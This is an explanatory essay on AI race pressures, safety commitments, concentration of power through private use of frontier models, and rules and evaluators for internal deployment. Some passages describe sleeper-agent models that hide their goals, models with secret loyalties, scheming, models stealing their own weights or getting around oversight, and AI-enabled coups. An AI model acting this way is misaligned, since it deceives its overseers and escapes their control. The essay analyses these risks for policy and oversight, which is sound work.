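In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not running AI companies, but their behaviour matches the threat in the racing model, where the leader gives up safety because the runner-up might.

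In *AI races*, Ord disputes that companies would race to the bottom, because every company would prefer some other arrangement. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research. In the racing model, two teams that are exactly level (Δ = 0) both choose no safety, so disaster is certain and each team's payoff is 0. If they instead toss a coin, and the loser drops out while the winner takes every precaution, each team's expected payoff is 1 − *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. That is 0.75 when *e* is 0.5, and 0.5 when *e* is 1, meaning each team hates losing as much as a disaster.

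The loser could break its promise to stop and go on developing in secret, so before slowing down, the winner would have to know that the loser had stopped.

Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* revises this result. Teams may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but they may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Leads usually last a few weeks, so the leading companies would often discover that they are close.

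### How much internal use goes to safety

The pressure would matter less if companies set aside a fixed share of their resources for safety. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment and promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years.

Many people inside and outside the company understood this as a promise to the new team. Critics say the team never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and later told US senators that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say many teams would contribute, which partly supports this account. But it described the commitment as being for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general.

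OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have bought far more since. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI now uses ten times the 2023 amount in a year, the promise covers 0.5% of its current use.

Safety researchers expect a company under heavy pressure to give safety work only a small share of its computing power. Buck Shlegeris's post *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical careless company with ten worried employees, who in some places get 3% of its computing power. One reader started from 1%, since the ten would be among about 1,000 researchers, then lowered the estimate to about 0.3% because the company would value their work less than that of other researchers.

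Over a 105-day pre-release interval, a safety team with 3% of the company's computing power gets as much computing as the whole company uses in about three days. With 0.3%, it gets about eight hours' worth, and with 20%, 21 days' worth. Raising the share from 3% to 20% therefore gives the team as much computing as making the interval nearly seven times as long, without delaying the release.

The closest published figure to a split between safety and capability work is a count of staff at Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens of technical employees Anthropic moved to safety and security came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. More than 100 people are now following them, including some of its senior technical leaders. These people would otherwise have made models more capable or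 cheaper to run, so moving them is a real sacrifice. But without the number who stayed behind, these counts don't show what share of staff moved.

Anthropic's 26% figure measures how much of the research Claude leads, which could rise just as fast at a company that did no safety work. A more useful figure would be the share of the newest model's internal use that goes to safety in each month before release. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety work, because the meaning of "safety" can easily expand, as OpenAI's dispute over the 20% shows.

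### From a dropped pledge to common limits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if those safeguards were not ready, even if its competitors did not pause. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff got Mythos Preview, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change.

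This is close to the leader's strategy in the racing model, in which safety depends on how far ahead the leader is. The condition is there because a company that stops without a lead lets a competitor that may be less careful take first place. But leads that last seven weeks would rarely meet the condition, and the company itself decides what counts as significant. In November Anthropic delayed its training run without claiming a large lead, which went further than its policy required.

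After companies stopped promising to pause alone, proposals shifted to a joint slowdown. In June Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A company that makes such a call does not have to slow down unless the others agree. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock-market listing days earlier.

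In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

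The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

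Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators help with the problem in Ord's coin toss because they can give each company some assurance that the others are keeping their promises.

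*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to stop development at agreed thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects AI to contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, which could make capabilities grow faster than monitoring improves.

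Pachocki would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ over a passage of *n* tokens, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

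Companies can apply this measure to any language model, including one they have not released. But they would have to use the same hidden text, because a model that has seen the text before scores too well, and they would have to correct for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text. Pachocki therefore wants other measurements as well.

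A common limit would directly reduce the pressure to build the next model. In the racing model, companies cut safety to get ahead, but none could get past a limit that all of them kept. The leading company would lose its lead while it waited at the limit, but it would no longer need that lead to do safety work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, so it is not yet clear whether it would affect any model that companies plan to build soon.

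Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked for legislation instead. Johnson describes two ways to slow development that Amodei is open to. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of more capable models until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland supports letting the government block models but would rather slow development by limiting computing power. He thinks decisions to block a model will rest on contested judgements because no one can measure these risks well.

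### What the companies have agreed

The main joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as an industry self-regulation framework with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

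| Commitment by early December 2026 | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| Internal controls and outside auditors | The six companies that signed the Accord |
| Outside evaluators with close access | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | Anthropic |
| Publishing the perplexity of its models over time | OpenAI |
| A common limit on development | Nobody |

Of the commitments in the table, only Anthropic's 14 days stops a company from using its newest model at full speed to work on the next one. Altman argues that the Accord's promise to develop shared standards gives companies a reason to discuss perplexity. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models and challenge one another's safety cases by the time the models are first used, which would bring the checks forward from release to internal use.

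OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is trying to change that by publishing its perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. *Information Hazards in AI Races* suggests that publishing such figures without a limit carries a risk. If they show that several companies are nearly level, each may conclude that being slightly less cautious would put it ahead.

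With an agreement among US companies, each company could also stop worrying about a rival seven weeks behind and focus on its lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates at up to 6 to 12 months. That is enough for the six months of safety work in the invented example, but Lifland thinks the real work needs many years. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail. So far the two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not limit development.

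### The case against slowing down

Competition with China is also the most common argument against slowing down. It is part of why Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. Mowshowitz accepts the concern about China but thinks that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports bills on chip exports for this purpose. If they work, they would lengthen the US lead and leave more time for safety work.

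Other opponents distrust whoever would have the power to slow AI down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure. In his view, Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

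Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent the regulator from making arbitrary or secret decisions, though he leaves the details open. The complaint about newcomers is harder to answer. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare a small company today, but they would apply to it as soon as it became a serious competitor, when it would have the least experience of meeting them.

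Trump also opposes broad restrictions on AI development. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections make new legislation more likely to reach him, and The Straits Times expects him to clash with the incoming Congress.

Companies that slow down alone risk being overtaken. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on the coding agent index of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model until January.

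## Power in the hands of developers that keep the best models

The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the more safety work it can do with it, but the more time it also has to use the model for its own benefit. Some writers worry that this could give the company's leaders too much power, even if the model does exactly what they want. Their argument has four premises:

1. Sole use of the best model gives a company an advantage over everyone else.
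2. The advantage grows if the company uses the model to build better ones.
3. Only a few people decide how the company uses the model.
4. Outsiders can't see what those people do with it, so they can't object in time.

### Two accounts of the danger

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, predicts that companies will release less as their models improve. AI companies now earn money by selling access, but a model that could replace AI researchers might be worth more if used only inside the company. A company with hundreds of researchers could gain the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers. Releasing the model would give rivals the same help.

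Stix and colleagues also explain why outsiders might not notice. Rapid progress has so far needed more chips and electricity, which are hard to hide, but if AI improves the algorithms, a company can advance on the hardware it already has. In their example, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power. If automated research raised this to 9 times a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean 27 times a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

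They describe two ways such a company could gain power over a government. The government might come to depend on the company's AI for intelligence or military planning without anyone intending it. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers might use the model to pursue their own ends, perhaps starting with projects that look harmless.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study deliberate seizures of power. Past coups needed the help of many people, who could refuse or warn others. If each person in a plot has a 2% chance of revealing it, a plot of 100 people stays secret about 13% of the time, and a plot of ten about 82% of the time. AI workers could make the smaller plot feasible. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system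 as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make a coup more likely:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems that replace soldiers or officials obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve the public but secretly serve whoever built them in that way.
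- **Exclusive access:** a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies rely on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous before that, so it is the risk most relevant to unreleased models. It also makes the other two easier to create, because a chief executive with sole use of a model skilled at AI research could have it build hidden loyalties into later models.

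The main ways of carrying out a coup that Stix and colleagues describe come from Davidson and colleagues, so the two reports are not independent evidence. Both groups argue from scenarios, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

### Whether the advantage grows

Mythos Preview supports the first premise, at least for hacking, but OpenAI released a model that matched it on AISI's simulated attack only 58 days later.

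The second premise needs more care, because a company can get further ahead in ability without getting further ahead in time. Suppose a rival always reaches the same level of ability 58 days after the leader. If better models speed up the leader's research, equally good models speed up the rival's research 58 days later. The lead stays at 58 days, but the leader makes more progress in that time, so the gap in ability grows.

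How much a developer gains from a lead depends on how far AI automates research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce as much AI progress as three years at recent rates. At that pace, which is nine times the recent one, a 58-day lead would equal about 17 months of progress at recent rates.

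To lengthen the lead itself, the company would need some other advantage. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their training runs. They also expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier, because the cost of developing a leading model grows about 2.5-fold each year. But the computing power needed to match a given model falls about threefold each year. If the cost of matching it falls equally fast, a developer with a fixed budget would fall about five and a half months further behind the leader each year.

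Davidson and colleagues also give evidence against their forecast of concentration. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Theft and cheaper training methods could also help other developers catch up. They consider these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration.

Compounding has not yet given any company a lasting lead, judging by the seven-week median in Epoch AI's count, so the second premise is about what might happen once AI does most of the research.

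### How few people decide

The third premise is only partly true today. Senior managers decide whether to release a model, but many employees know what the company has. Employees of several companies signed the July statement on pacing AI research, and details of the debates over unreleased models reached Axios in November. A chief executive who used a model for a political plot would have to hide the plot from employees like these.

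Davidson and colleagues expect this check to weaken. As models become more dangerous, companies will let fewer employees use them. If AI takes over the research, companies will also need fewer researchers. Their leaders may still demand full, unmonitored access, for example by arguing that it makes them more productive.

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access to staff who need it, which makes theft and misuse by employees harder. But each such limit, like the one Anthropic placed on a frontier model in November, also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse by the company's leaders. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security controls that even senior executives can't bypass.

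The check also depends on whether staff feel able to speak. According to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni, who had worked on Stix and colleagues' report at Apollo, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

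### Commercial advantage, political influence and seizure of power

"Too much power" could mean an unfair advantage in business, undue influence over governments or a takeover of the state. The evidence is strongest for an unfair business advantage and weakest for a takeover.

**Commercial advantage.** Anthropic already decides who can use some of its models' strongest abilities. It blocks Fable 5 from giving certain kinds of help with building frontier models, but uses its own models for that work. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists JP Morgan Chase among the partners that received Mythos Preview. A bank that finds its security flaws months before its competitors find theirs gains a modest business advantage. But withholding a model also costs sales, so exclusive use does not necessarily make a company richer.

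**Political influence.** AI companies clearly have political influence, which comes from their money, their expertise and the importance of their products. They contributed extensively to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and six signed an accord with the US president in September. There is no published case of a company using an unreleased model to sway a government. Governments can also overrule the companies, as the US did when an export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. That could become harder if a government came to rely on a single company's model for defence or intelligence work, because such an order would then also harm the government.

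No AI company is known to have tried to seize power, but there is some evidence that parts of such an attempt are technically possible. Davidson and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. The forum post argues that Mythos Preview lets a smaller group with less expertise attack important infrastructure, perhaps when the disruption would help a coup.

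Disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, though. Someone who shuts down a power grid still needs soldiers, police and officials to obey them afterwards, and those are mostly people. Davidson and colleagues say that their scenarios need AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and better than the top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design. They take the risk seriously because a ruler who didn't depend on anyone's cooperation would be very hard to remove, so such a coup might be permanent.

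### A company that publishes its safety work

The objection is hardest to apply to a company that keeps a model private but publishes every safety result and patch. Such a company gives away much of what it gains from the model. Rivals can use its alignment methods, and everyone who installs the patches is safer.

Publishing the flaws doesn't remove the first premise, because the company can still use the model for anything else. A patch fixes one flaw, but only the company can use the model to look for the next. Outsiders also can't check that the company has published every flaw it found. Suppose it finds 1,000 flaws, reports 990 and keeps ten to use in attacks. Other people had independently found about 38% of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's model could exploit. If they had the same chance of finding each of the ten, the chance that they would find all ten is less than 1 in 10,000, so the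 company would almost certainly have at least one left.

The second premise depends on whether the company also does capabilities research with the model. If it does, it can publish all its safety work and still pull ahead. If it uses the model only for safety work until release, as Anthropic does for the first 14 days, its advantage can't compound as the argument describes, although work that improves both safety and capabilities would still help it somewhat. The objection mostly applies to private capabilities research, which a company can stop without giving up safety work.

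To answer the rest of the objection, the company would have to show what else it does with the model. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Outsiders could then see whether a company that claims to be doing safety work is spending most of its computing power on something else.

### Why wider access is not a complete answer

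Sharing the model is the obvious remedy for exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same abilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country because others could use theirs to resist. The AI Futures Project also favours earlier release, mainly because it fears what models might do inside companies.

But wide release also gives the model to attackers. Suppose 100 groups have a dangerous tool, and each has a 1% chance of trying to misuse it. There is about a 63% chance that at least one tries, compared with 1% if only one company has it. In an attempted coup, the other 99 groups could use the same tool to resist. Against a new pathogen, equal access helps much less, because one group can cause enormous harm before the others have a vaccine. Hacking falls in between, since defenders can use the model too but need time to install patches.

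Releasing a model also helps rivals, some of which may be less careful than its developer. Stix and colleagues note that keeping the best models private might slow the race in one respect, because competitors could not learn from them. This benefits the public only if the leading company is trustworthy, and the objection questions whether it is.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share AI abilities with several independent groups, though not necessarily with the public, so that no small group has sole use of the best AI. Glasswing shares access this way, but Anthropic chose the partners, and choosing who gets a valuable tool is itself a form of power. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to merge the leading developers into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. Under a single project, no outside group would have AI good enough to audit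 its models, and the army and the civil service would depend on one supplier.

### What the law requires before release

The fourth premise, that outsiders can't see what happens inside a company, depends partly on the law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main American and European rules as of January 2026. Most duties to publish information about a particular model begin when a company gives it to outsiders, but several rules also cover internal use.

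California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The law also protects employees who report certain risks.

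New York's RAISE Act has very similar rules, with a 72-hour limit for reporting most incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, but it has no comparable protection for whistleblowers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). WXXI News reported in October that registration was due to begin in November 2026.

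EU rules are less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal use. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must assess severe risks throughout a model's life. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. Maheshwari and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the act does not say explicitly whether its duties for the most capable models apply to internal use.

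This uncertainty matters most for the detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results. Companies must provide these when they place a model on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mostly a general description of the company's safety procedures. But the act's introductory text treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If regulators applied this to internal systems, they could ask for the detailed reports too.

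| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What regulators learn about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Applies since August 2025 | General safety procedures and serious incidents, possibly a detailed report |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries and incidents |
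| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill, introduced in September 2025 | Code, data and weights, if the regulator asks for them |

The public learns much less than regulators do. It can read a company's general framework before release, but summaries of risks from internal use are confidential. The federal bill would let officials see more than any current law does, but its main penalty is a ban on release, which doesn't threaten a company that plans to keep its model private.

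### Gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three gaps that recur across these rules:

- **Unclear scope:** neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company may be able to describe everyday use of a model as research or testing.
- **Fixed assessments of changing systems:** a company may assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. Each change may look too small to report, and the company usually decides what counts as a significant one.
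- **Missing information:** a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of. The state laws require summaries of a company's risk assessments, not the test results behind them, and give regulators no way to check the summaries independently.

The timing of reports matters too. If a company reports every 91 days and starts using a new model internally at a random point between two reports, the chance that a report falls due within 42 days is about 46%. Mythos Preview spent 42 days inside Anthropic before its announcement, so under such a schedule a similar model could easily reach outside partners before any regular report mentioned it. A report would always fall due within the 105 days before Fable 5's release, but it might contain only a short summary.

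Kwon and Casper suggest that duties should depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it or whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. The company would still have to tell the regulator honestly what the system does. A limit on the computing power a company may use to run a model before assessing it would be easier to check but might miss a dangerous model that uses little. They point out that nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, while most AI regulators wait for the company to report.

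### A common format for risk reports

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. It covers two dangers, a model that acts on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses it. For each one, the company would give evidence about three things:

- **Means:** whether the model or the person is able to do serious harm.
- **Motive:** whether they are inclined to.
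- **Opportunity:** whether the company's controls would let them do it undetected.

The company would then argue that using the model internally adds no significant risk beyond that of public AI systems. If a new model or an incident seriously weakened this argument, the company would have to send a full update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months. Each report would include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any missing evidence.

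A report like this could help outsiders test the second premise. Maheshwari and colleagues would ask how much of the company's software work the model can do, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. Regulators who received these figures every quarter could see automation speeding up before its results reached the public.

The format is less useful against the leaders of a company. It relies on the company's background checks, access limits and monitoring to stop dangerous insiders. A chief executive can influence all of these and also oversees the people who write the report. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to send the section on insiders to regulators confidentially, because publishing it could help a thief, but then outside researchers couldn't check whether the controls apply to top managers.

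### What companies have said about internal use

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about internal use of their models. The answers varied widely. One company had finished its outside safety tests before wide internal use, and another only afterwards. A third had finished beforehand the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

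One company had no formal risk requirements for internal use, while another said it applied the same effort to internal use as to public release. Some restricted models without safeguards to staff who needed them for research. One kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. Another wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" but didn't say which safeguards it required. None selected the options for analysing all internal use or for monitoring it live.

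OpenAI answered that models at or approaching the "Critical" level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It had no such model at the time, but in September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, according to its *Path to Astra*. The answers are partly out of date, and nobody outside the companies verified them. They do show that some companies were willing to admit having weak rules or none, which suggests that asking companies can sometimes reveal what a law doesn't require them to disclose.

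### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers training as well as release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company promises to do the following:

1. Monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't break into computer systems.
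2. Have an internal team check that this works and that staff correct any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and receive the reports.

The fourth promise partly answers the third premise, since directors independent of management would hear about problems from people other than the chief executive. But the reports go to the company's own board, so they don't by themselves inform the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. A company could therefore choose an auditor who asks easier questions.

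IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor risks only its reputation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with employee-like access, often called embedded evaluators, can look at internal use as it happens. No law in force requires this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic wants METR to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because much of the relevant information is too sensitive to publish.

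Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access like that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance.

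These terms meet some of the demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also says evaluators should control what they write and disclose how much access they had. They should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.

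Accenture, a consulting firm and another of Anthropic's evaluators, has trouble meeting the condition on business ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture may still do good work, but it has a reason not to offend a partner. METR is in a better position, but it also has a relationship to protect because it depends on Anthropic for access to the systems it examines.

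OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. He thinks they may be a first step towards it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators need enough resources as well as access, and that their findings must influence the company's decisions. Apollo suggests that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute each one. For instance, if a company claims that its monitors would catch a model trying to steal its own weights, an evaluator could test that claim. Apollo now has a direct interest in how such rules turn out, because it is one of OpenAI's evaluators.

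This approach works best for claims about models. Apollo's principles address scheming, but a model that faithfully carried out an executive's improper orders could pass every test for scheming. To find that kind of misuse, evaluators would have to examine what the company's leaders ask the model to do and how much computing power those leaders control. They would also need permission to report their findings to someone other than those leaders.
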